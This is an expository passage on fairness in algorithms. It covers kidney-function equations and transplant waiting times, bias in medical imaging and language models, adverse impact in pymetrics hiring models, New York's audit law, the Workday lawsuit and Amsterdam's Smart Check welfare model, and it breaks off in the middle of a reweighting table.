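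How the error is split between Black patients and others depends on who is in the development data. About 31% of the people in that data were Black, compared with roughly 13% of the US population, which *Retaining Race* calls a distortion. When the developers varied the Black share from zero to 100%, the error in each group changed, but the gap between the groups did not. With fewer Black participants, the curve would have fitted other patients better and Black patients worse, so a seemingly neutral sample that matched the US population would have put most of the error on Black patients.

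The 2021 equation looks fairer than the 2009 one on another measure doctors often use, the share of estimates that fall within 30% of the measured value. Under the 2009 equation, that share was 85.1% for Black participants and 89.5% for others. Under the 2021 equation, the figures were 87.2% and 86.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. So the new equation made large errors about equally common in both groups but widened the gap between their typical errors.

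These averages are weak evidence about transplants. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the test had a measured GFR below 30, so hardly any were near the threshold of 20.

Under the 2021 equation, the estimate for the Black man in the example falls from 20.9 to about 19, so he now qualifies. The estimate for a white man of the same age with slightly lower creatinine rises from 19.0 to about 20.3, so he no longer does. The developers projected that the change would add about 620,000 Black adults to those classified as having chronic kidney disease and remove about 3.15 million other adults. Some of the people added will get earlier treatment, and some of those removed will avoid a false diagnosis, but others will be wrongly diagnosed or have real disease missed.

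The task force had to decide which of these errors to accept. Its report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, openly states that one reason for choosing the 2021 equation was that the potential harms did not fall disproportionately on any one group. That is a defensible value choice, but it differs from choosing the equation with the smallest total error or the smallest gap.

European laboratory specialists considered the same equations and chose differently. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that their federation kept the 2009 equation without separate values for Black people because they make up a smaller share of Europe's population. This choice, shown in the second row of the table, keeps the estimates accurate for most Europeans but leaves Black patients with the largest error of any option.

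That disagreement may have only modest practical effects for most people. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the equations in 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. The 2021 equation gave lower estimates for people of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin and slightly higher ones for everyone else, and it classified somewhat more people of African ancestry as having kidney disease. But the equations agreed almost completely on who had the disease. The choice of equation matters most to people near a threshold, such as transplant candidates.

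The last two rows of the table suggest that measuring something better than creatinine could avoid much of the argument. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, pooled 12 studies with 44,721 participants. For equations based on creatinine, the typical error in Black participants ranged from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low, depending on the equation and the study. For equations based on cystatin C alone, the average error was 0.5 or less in both groups. The task force also called for wider use of cystatin C, especially to confirm a creatinine result. In 2021, though, few laboratories routinely measured cystatin C, whereas they could adopt the new creatinine equation at once.

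### Giving back the waiting time

On 27 July 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the US transplant system, barred hospitals from using any GFR equation with a race variable for its purposes. That helped future candidates but did not correct the waiting time of those who had already been listed late, so a second rule took effect on 5 January 2023. It gave every kidney programme a year to search its list for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier and to ask the network to backdate their waiting time.

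To be eligible, a candidate must be registered with the network as Black or African American and have a record of an estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or less without race (OPTN, 2025). The remedy therefore depends on race, which the formula no longer uses. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes a proposal that programmes keep a written procedure for confirming each candidate's race, and reports concerns that careless procedures would exclude people of mixed background.

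A study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues found that 21,119 kidney transplant candidates had received credit for extra waiting time by June 2025 (HealthDay, *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals*, 2026). The median credit was 1.7 years, a large correction when a typical wait lasts three to five years, and the credits totaled 51,061 years. Of these candidates, 7,484 had received a kidney by the end of the study.

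Khazanchi's team also compared transplant rates before and after the rule. Among Black candidates, the rate rose immediately by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings and then slowly declined. Among all other candidates, the rate did not change significantly at first and then showed the same slow decline. In a commentary on the study, Ebony Boulware of Wake Forest University took this as a sign that the policy had not harmed patients of other races. The data support that claim for group averages. But organs are scarce, and moving one person up the list moves someone else down unless the supply grows. The overall transplant rate rose during the study, which would have hidden some of this effect.

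Official figures show a similar pattern. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the July 2022 ban on race-based equations with the two years after it. Black patients' share of kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. The share of Black candidates who joined the waiting list before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. Black candidates' chance of a transplant from a deceased donor within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%, while white candidates' chance rose from 20.6% to 21.8%. Because the waiting-time correction began only five months after the ban, the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two rules. Deaths on the list fell in every group, so the decline cannot be clearly attributed to either rule.

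The correction also missed many people. Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some never had a claim, because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys had already failed. Others probably had a claim and no paperwork. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black candidates whom the network had identified for review:

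| Outcome | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory results on file | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| No longer on the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 gained an average of 2.7 years, and one gained 21. The 104 without records may have had blood tests in an emergency room or at an independent laboratory whose files the centre could not see, or they may not have had the right tests early enough. A remedy that depends on old test results works best for patients who had regular care. Those with the least care may have lost just as much time but be unable to prove it. Obayemi and colleagues suggest assigning staff to help patients track down old results. Undoing the old formula's effects has required searching through decades of files, and the search still depends on how much effort each hospital makes.

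### Race in medical images

Kidney specialists could see the race term in their equation and take it out, but a model that reads X-rays has no such term. It turns the pixels into millions of internal numbers, any of which may carry information about race.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone and tested them on images from other sources. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays and between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans. The obvious explanations did not account for these scores, since body mass index alone gave 0.55 and the pattern of diseases gave 0.61. The models could still predict race when the researchers filtered out fine detail or coarse structure, so developers could not remove the signal by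 cropping or blurring a single feature.

A model that can detect race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether models do so in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, which later appeared in *Nature Medicine*. They trained models to find disease in chest X-rays and measured how much information about race, sex and age the models' internal numbers contained. They also compared error rates between groups, including how often a model classified a sick patient as healthy. They found that models did use these characteristics as shortcuts, which are patterns that help predict a diagnosis in the training data but are not signs of the disease.

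Next they applied several debiasing methods, including adversarial training. On new images from the same source as the training data, the methods narrowed the gaps between groups and kept overall performance about the same. The team then tested the models on X-rays from other sources, using six collections from around the world in all. The fairness did not reliably carry over, and a model with small gaps on images from the training source could have large gaps on images from other sources. The team also examined skin and eye images, so the problem is not limited to chest X-rays.

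One plausible reason is that a debiasing method balances errors for one hospital's patients, scanners and diagnostic habits. If the second hospital's older patients are sicker, or its scanners produce slightly different images, the errors change by different amounts in different groups and are no longer balanced. A developer who picks the model with the smallest gap at the first hospital may have picked one that suits that hospital unusually well. Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal numbers held the least demographic information tended to be fairer at new sites. Choosing models by that measure is therefore a better rule than choosing the smallest gap, though it doesn't guarantee fairness.

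They advise continuing to check a model after it is installed. Under current US processes, they note, a product's creator assesses how well it works, and nobody has to test it on outside data. Monitoring fairness at the hospital that uses the model may be more useful than any assurance given when it is sold. It is also harder, because each hospital needs enough patients in each group, and reliable diagnoses for them, to detect a difference.

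Newer image models learn from large collections of scans paired with doctors' written reports, so they can look for many diseases without separate training for each. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025, tested such models on five collections of chest X-rays. The models still missed disease more often in groups such as women and Black patients, and most often in Black women. These gaps were larger than those of qualified radiologists. The result complicates the argument that bias is easier to fix in algorithms than in people, because the radiologists were less biased to begin with.

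Debiasing has worked better elsewhere in medicine than these results might suggest. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk (2024), in *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies*, list successful reductions of racial bias in tasks from diagnosing burns to predicting postpartum depression. They also note that patients may prefer systems that ignore race and gender, while doctors may consider both necessary for a correct diagnosis. Better engineering would not settle that disagreement, and Yang and colleagues take a side in it by treating demographic information as a shortcut to remove. The case for removing it seems strong for race on a chest X-ray but weaker for age, since many diseases become more common as people get older.

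### Patients' identities in medical language models

With a language model, researchers can change a patient's identity and nothing else, which is impossible with an X-ray. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues took 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented, and wrote each in 32 versions. One version gave no social information. The other 31 kept the symptoms the same but described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless, transgender or rich. Nine language models gave more than 1.7 million answers to questions about what care the patients should get. The researchers compared the answers for each group with the models' answers to the neutral version and with doctors' judgments.

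The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as the doctors considered necessary. They were also more likely to recommend a CT or MRI scan for patients described as rich, and often recommended only basic tests or none for those described as having low or middle incomes.

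Only the description changed, so it must have caused the differences. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of real patients, who differ in many ways at once. Several of the groups got more care, and a count of who receives treatment would not show the harm this can do. An unnecessary procedure carries risks, and an unwarranted psychiatric referral can distract from the complaint that brought the patient in.

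The experiment measured advice on written cases, and a doctor might have overruled much of it. Developers have released many newer models since, so the exact rates will have changed. But the method is easy to repeat, so a hospital could run the same test on its own cases before installing a model and after every update.

Removing a patient's identity from the text given to a model, in order to reduce bias, can also remove information relevant to care. This would probably do no harm for a sprained ankle, but a homeless patient with pneumonia may need a hospital bed when another patient with the same X-ray does not. The model cannot account for the homelessness if the text omits it.

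## A hiring tool that was debiased and still disadvantaged some groups

Employers rarely have a good reason to consider an applicant's race, and American law generally forbids it. The company pymetrics, which sold screening software to large employers, gave its models no information about race and tried to debias each one. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied the company's records and found that for dozens of jobs its models still recommended Black or Asian applicants at much lower rates than other groups.

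The records cover 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Researchers can seldom follow the same applicants across employers, let alone see what an algorithm recommended each time. The company shared the data voluntarily, under an agreement that allowed it to remove confidential business information but not to block publication.

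### How the company built and debiased its models

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning ability. The models scored applicants only on how they played, whereas many newer hiring tools use a language model to read CVs.

For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish people who already did the job from people in general. The client chose at least 50 current employees in the role, and their game results became the positive examples. The negative examples were random profiles from pymetrics' database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58.2% of applicants.

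The employer made the final decision. But positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection. This is reasonable for employers with that many applicants, although the researchers could not see whom employers interviewed or hired.

The system used current employment as its label. That is only a proxy for what an employer wants to know, which is who would do the job well, and it also depends on whom the employer hired in the past. KEYT, a broadcaster covering a similar dispute, describes the risk that a model trained on a mostly male or white workforce will learn to associate those characteristics with good candidates. A model given only game results could do this too if groups tend to play differently.

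To prevent this, pymetrics aimed to debias every model before a client used it. Outside researchers, in a study the company funded, inspected seven of the 555 models in the data and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact, the standard American measure of unequal selection. The sample was small, so it is not certain that all 555 models received the same treatment.

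### The four-fifths test

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, uses a two-part test for adverse impact. The first part compares selection rates:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

A group fails this part if its impact ratio is below 0.8 (four-fifths). If an employer selects 80 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for a job, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

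The second part asks whether the gap could easily be chance. The usual method divides the difference between the two selection rates by the amount that such differences typically vary by luck:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the two selection rates, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. A *z* of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant. In the example *z* is about 5.8, so the job shows adverse impact. If only ten people from each group had applied for the same job, and eight white and four Black applicants had been selected, the impact ratio would still be 0.5, but *z* would be about 1.8 and the job would pass.

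Adverse impact is a reason to investigate but does not prove that an employer broke the law. A selection method with unequal results can be lawful if it serves a business need, though a court may consider whether a less discriminatory method would serve that need equally well. The federal government has since moved away from judging employers by unequal outcomes, but pymetrics accepted the four-fifths test as the relevant measure.

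### Pooled results and individual jobs

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, every racial group passed. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or about 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis with the same conclusion.

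But nobody applies to all 156 employers at once, and the federal guidelines assess each job separately. Suppose that the job in the example is for an analyst, and a second job, for a warehouse worker, has the opposite pattern:

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 (Black applicants) |
| Warehouse worker | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.5 (white applicants) |
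| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.0 |

The pooled rates are equal, but the rates for each job fail the test badly. A preference for Black workers in warehouse hiring does not help a Black applicant who wants to be an analyst.

The researchers therefore repeated the test for each position, leaving out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. This left 772 positions for testing adverse impact on Black applicants and 883 for testing it on Asian applicants.

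| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The last two rows are easy to confuse, because one person can send several applications. Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to positions with adverse impact on them. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is higher.

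At the positions with adverse impact, equal selection rates would have produced 11,513 more recommendations for Black applicants and 29,320 more for Asian applicants. The number is larger for Asian applicants because far more of them applied.

Only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, compared with 82 for Black applicants, so the real jobs offset each other less than the two in the example. The pooled figures probably passed mainly because they combined the positions with large gaps with many that had small gaps or none. Grouping jobs into broad occupations also hid most of the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, but one in six positions failed.

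These percentages depend on how strictly the researchers guard against false alarms. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant gaps by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions. Without it, 17.6% of positions show adverse impact on Black applicants and 8.5% on Asian applicants. A regulator investigating a single employer might not apply the correction. The test also detects gaps more easily at positions with many applicants, which may partly explain why about a tenth of positions received a quarter of Black applications.

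Gender gaps were much rarer. Seventeen positions, or 1.75%, had adverse impact on women, and one had adverse impact on men. This could mean that the debiasing worked better for gender than for race, or that men and women play the games more similarly than racial groups do. Because the data include only models that pymetrics had debiased, it's impossible to tell which explanation is right or how much the debiasing reduced the racial gaps.

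The researchers also did not see enough of the development process to explain why gaps remained. One possible reason is that a model can treat groups similarly in its training data but not among the people who later apply. Chest X-ray models had a similar problem at new hospitals. A developer who aims only to pass the four-fifths test can also stop at a ratio of 0.81, which leaves little room for applicants to differ from the training sample. Whether a gap of almost a fifth is small enough is a value choice, and the company took its threshold from EEOC guidance.

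The data have other weaknesses. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues could not count the others and had to exclude many positions, so they expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact. But people who report their race may differ from those who don't, so the percentages could also be somewhat too high. Many applicants lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths test has no legal force and American racial categories may fit poorly. The records end in 2022, a few months after another company acquired pymetrics, and may not describe tools sold now.

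The largest gap in the evidence is that the researchers had no measure of job performance, so they could not test whether the games predict it. An employer has an argument for keeping a model that shows adverse impact if the games predict performance well, but if they predict it poorly, the model excludes people for no benefit.

It is also unclear whether human recruiters would have done better. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names at about 7% of positions. That is lower than the 10.6% at pymetrics, but the two figures measure different things. The economists made their applicants equally appealing, so a gap in responses showed that the employer reacted to the name. The real applicants at pymetrics may have differed in many ways. Some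 of the companies in the experiment probably used algorithms too.

### Rejection by every model

Debiasing usually aims to reduce gaps between groups. It does not help a person whom one vendor's models repeatedly reject. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many employers relying on the same or similar algorithms, and "systemic rejection" for a person being rejected from every position they apply to.

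At pymetrics the decisions were linked in two ways. First, some employers shared a model. The researchers found 42 models that served positions at more than one company, and anyone who applied to two companies with the same model got the same score at both, though few people did. The second link affected more applicants. Pymetrics stored their game results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so a bad performance carried over to every client they applied to in that period.

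Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each decision were an independent draw with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The researchers used a more careful baseline that accounted for each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate of systemic rejection exceeded it at every number of applications. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, were rejected from all ten. The result for four applications is firmer because it covers 35,712 people.

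A good selection process would produce some of this agreement between models. If an applicant is poorly suited to ten similar jobs, ten independent recruiters may all notice. The researchers concede that they cannot tell how many of the rejected applicants would have done well. They compared their results with the fictitious applications of Kline, Rose and Walters, where the rate of systemic rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. But those applicants were designed to be equally appealing, so employers had few real differences to agree about, which weakens the comparison as evidence against the shared vendor.

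The real records are also hard to interpret because a person who gets a job usually stops applying, so people who send ten applications are likely to include many whom earlier employers turned down. The researchers avoided this problem with a simulation. They chose 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their stored game results through its models, whether or not the applicants had applied for those jobs. Pymetrics could do this for 939 people and 495 models.

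Even the least successful person in the simulation was recommended by 52 of the 495 models, about 11%, though a recommendation only gets an applicant in front of a recruiter. Real applicants don't apply for that many kinds of job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They assumed that people who apply for the same job have similar interests, so for each person they listed the models that had assessed at least one other applicant to the same jobs, then drew models from that list at random. An applicant would need to be assessed by 25 models to reduce the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

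The simulation strongly supports the view that biased algorithms are easier to examine than biased people. Nobody could ask hundreds of recruiters to reconsider 939 applicants under identical conditions, and even if someone did, the recruiters might answer differently the second time. A vendor can rerun its models exactly, at little cost, and could use the results to see which applicants it keeps excluding, but the vendor has to agree to do this. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

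### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, already requires employers that use an automated tool to hire or promote people to commission an independent audit every year, publish the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. It was the world's first law to mandate published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The audit must include impact ratios, according to *NYC Local Law 144*, a guide from DCI Consulting, a firm that advises employers. The audits cover race and gender but not age or disability.

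The city's rules allow a vendor to give an auditor data from many employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that the official worked example appears to merge all the data before calculating the ratios. By that method, the pymetrics models would pass with a lowest ratio of about 0.90, and a client could rely on this result even if the model for its own position had a ratio of 0.5. The researchers recommend that auditors test each position separately.

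Pooling is useful because small employers may have too few applicants for a reliable test. Even in the very large pymetrics data set, more than half of the positions had too little information to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. An auditor could report both results, with the pooled ratio as a supplement for positions too small to assess alone.

So far the more basic problem is that few employers publish anything. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that the requirements apply only if the tool plays a predominant role in the decision, so an employer whose managers have the main say can consider itself exempt. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is exempt,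 uses no such tool or is ignoring the law.

Most of the published audits showed no ratio below four-fifths. The researchers who searched for the audits suspected that employers were posting only good results, since an audit that shows adverse impact could help an applicant sue. They suggested that a company's lawyers might consider breaking Local Law 144 less risky than publishing such an audit. If so, the published audits are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

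Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The state's auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city department responsible for the law had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100percentbronx (2025) adds that the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. The department has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would produce more audits but would not change how the audits pool their data.

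### The lawsuit against Workday

Applicants who suspect a hiring tool of discrimination can also go to court, but they must obtain the evidence themselves. The leading American case began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, a large supplier of hiring software. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its tools and was rejected every time. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that some of the plaintiffs' rejections allegedly arrived within hours. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and the plaintiffs argue that the software could have used this as a proxy for race.

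The plaintiffs also claim that Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing workforces, much as pymetrics did, and so reproduces their biases. Workday disputes this. A spokesperson told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that customers keep full control of hiring and that the technology "looks only at job qualifications", not at traits such as race, age or disability.

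In the pymetrics study, models that scored only game results still produced adverse impact, so ignoring those traits would not be a complete defence. The study is not evidence against Workday, whose products work differently and which no court has found to discriminate.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims based on disparate impact, the legal theory that a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under her reasoning Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening applicants, whether or not its customers are liable. Otherwise, a vendor that designs a model and the employers that use it could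 each blame the other.

Getting the data has been harder. Workday told ITPro that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, and the plaintiffs asked to see its bias-testing data. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, which made them confidential. She also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to demand that data from them. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) advises other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays confidential. A company that follows this advice can still find and repair bias in its models, but outsiders cannot check whether it has.

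The missing data now affect the central dispute over whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join an age-discrimination claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at that stage. More than 15,000 people have joined since. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify wider classes as well.

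Workday opposed both groups in two filings on 10 November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim. The three features at issue came from two companies, were trained on different data and work only if a customer switches them on. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not record it.

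Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to treating any single rejection as proof. But most job applications fail with or without AI, so finding out whether the software makes a difference would require comparing each group's selection rates at employers that use it and at employers that do not. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

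## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam gave outsiders far more access to its model than Workday gave the applicants suing it, who could not get the results of its bias tests. In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked the city for the code and documents behind Smart Check, a model it was developing to screen welfare applications, and the city sent them at once. Privacy law kept officials from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the reporters instead wrote their own tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Outsiders can therefore follow the model's debiasing from its training data to its use on real applicants.

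The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a scandal broke over how the Dutch tax authority policed childcare benefits. According to *AI Debris* (2026), the authority had used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag potentially fraudulent applications. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reports that the algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the national government resigned in 2021, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Officials took until the end of 2025 to assess more than 69,000 claims for redress. The average payment to a recognised victim was €40,400, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal,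 the Dutch parliament.

Amsterdam had also once used a crude scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as signs of risk, and it now wanted a model it could defend.

### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send a suspicious one to investigators. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, sometimes unannounced. This can delay the applicant's money. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases.

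Amsterdam intended Smart Check to replace caseworkers' initial review. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform caseworkers. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

The model could flag an application for investigation but could not reject it. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application really deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

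The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that builds a score largely by adding up separate contributions from each input, so staff can see which facts raised a person's score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and its designers also tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

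The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the label was whether an application had proved "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city admitted its staff interpreted this label subjectively. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a civic AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with more fraud.

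Another weakness of the sample was that it included only people whom the city had already decided to investigate, although the model was meant to screen everyone. More than half of the people in the sample were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

### The Participation Council's objection

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. The Smart Check team first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

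Its reasons appear on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. The version that members saw used year of birth, and they considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. They also wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing so much personal data to catch so few people was disproportionate. Finally, they were concerned that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

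The developers responded by removing age and other variables that could introduce bias. This addressed the first objection, but the other two were about whether the city should score applicants at all, so changing the inputs could not address them.

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. "There was too much emotion in that group," he told the reporters, and he thought its members feared another scandal. This may explain why they were hard to persuade, but it does not answer their point about proportion. The city could have given a better reply. More than half of its existing investigations of applicants found nothing wrong, so a more accurate screen would trouble fewer innocent people. The council's own figure roughly fits this argument. If caseworkers flag 7% and more than half of those investigations find nothing, about 3%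 of people have something wrong with their case. But the reply depends on the model being more accurate than the caseworkers, which the city had yet to show.

The council's advice was not binding, and the city went ahead. Amsterdam's elected city council had even less influence. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt that officials were informing members rather than asking them to decide.

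### The first test

The city measured bias by the false positive share, the percentage of all the people in a group who were wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that the model's main harm was needless investigations, which should fall equally on every group. They also considered the false discovery rate, the percentage of flagged people who had done nothing wrong, but thought it reflected the efficiency of the predictions more than their effect on vulnerable groups.

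That reasoning is open to dispute, because equal false discovery rates would mean that a flag is equally strong evidence against a Dutch and a foreign applicant. But the city's choice had a practical advantage, because officials could calculate the false positive share by checking only the applications the model flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also have needed to know how many unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong.

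In May 2022 the city ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse Reports published the figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

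| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. By the false positive rate, the difference was 70%. But in the last row, flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong than flags on non-Dutch applicants. Using that measure, the city would have concluded that its model was biased against Dutch people.

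The city then ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they install a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than foreigners.

So the model had not simply copied the caseworkers' choices. One possible explanation is that caseworkers sent foreign applicants to investigators only on stronger evidence, so those investigations found problems more often. The model, which was trained on the investigators' findings, could then have linked the circumstances of foreign applicants to faulty applications, even though the caseworkers had been more lenient towards them.

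### Reweighting the training data

The developers knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if they could not correct the bias. They turned to reweighting. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set the influence of each training example with this formula:

weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

The numerator is how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose the training data contain 100 people with a non-Western nationality and 100 with a Western nationality, and 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are labelled investigation-worthy. Each group makes up half of the data, and so does each label.

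| Group and label | People | Weight | People × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
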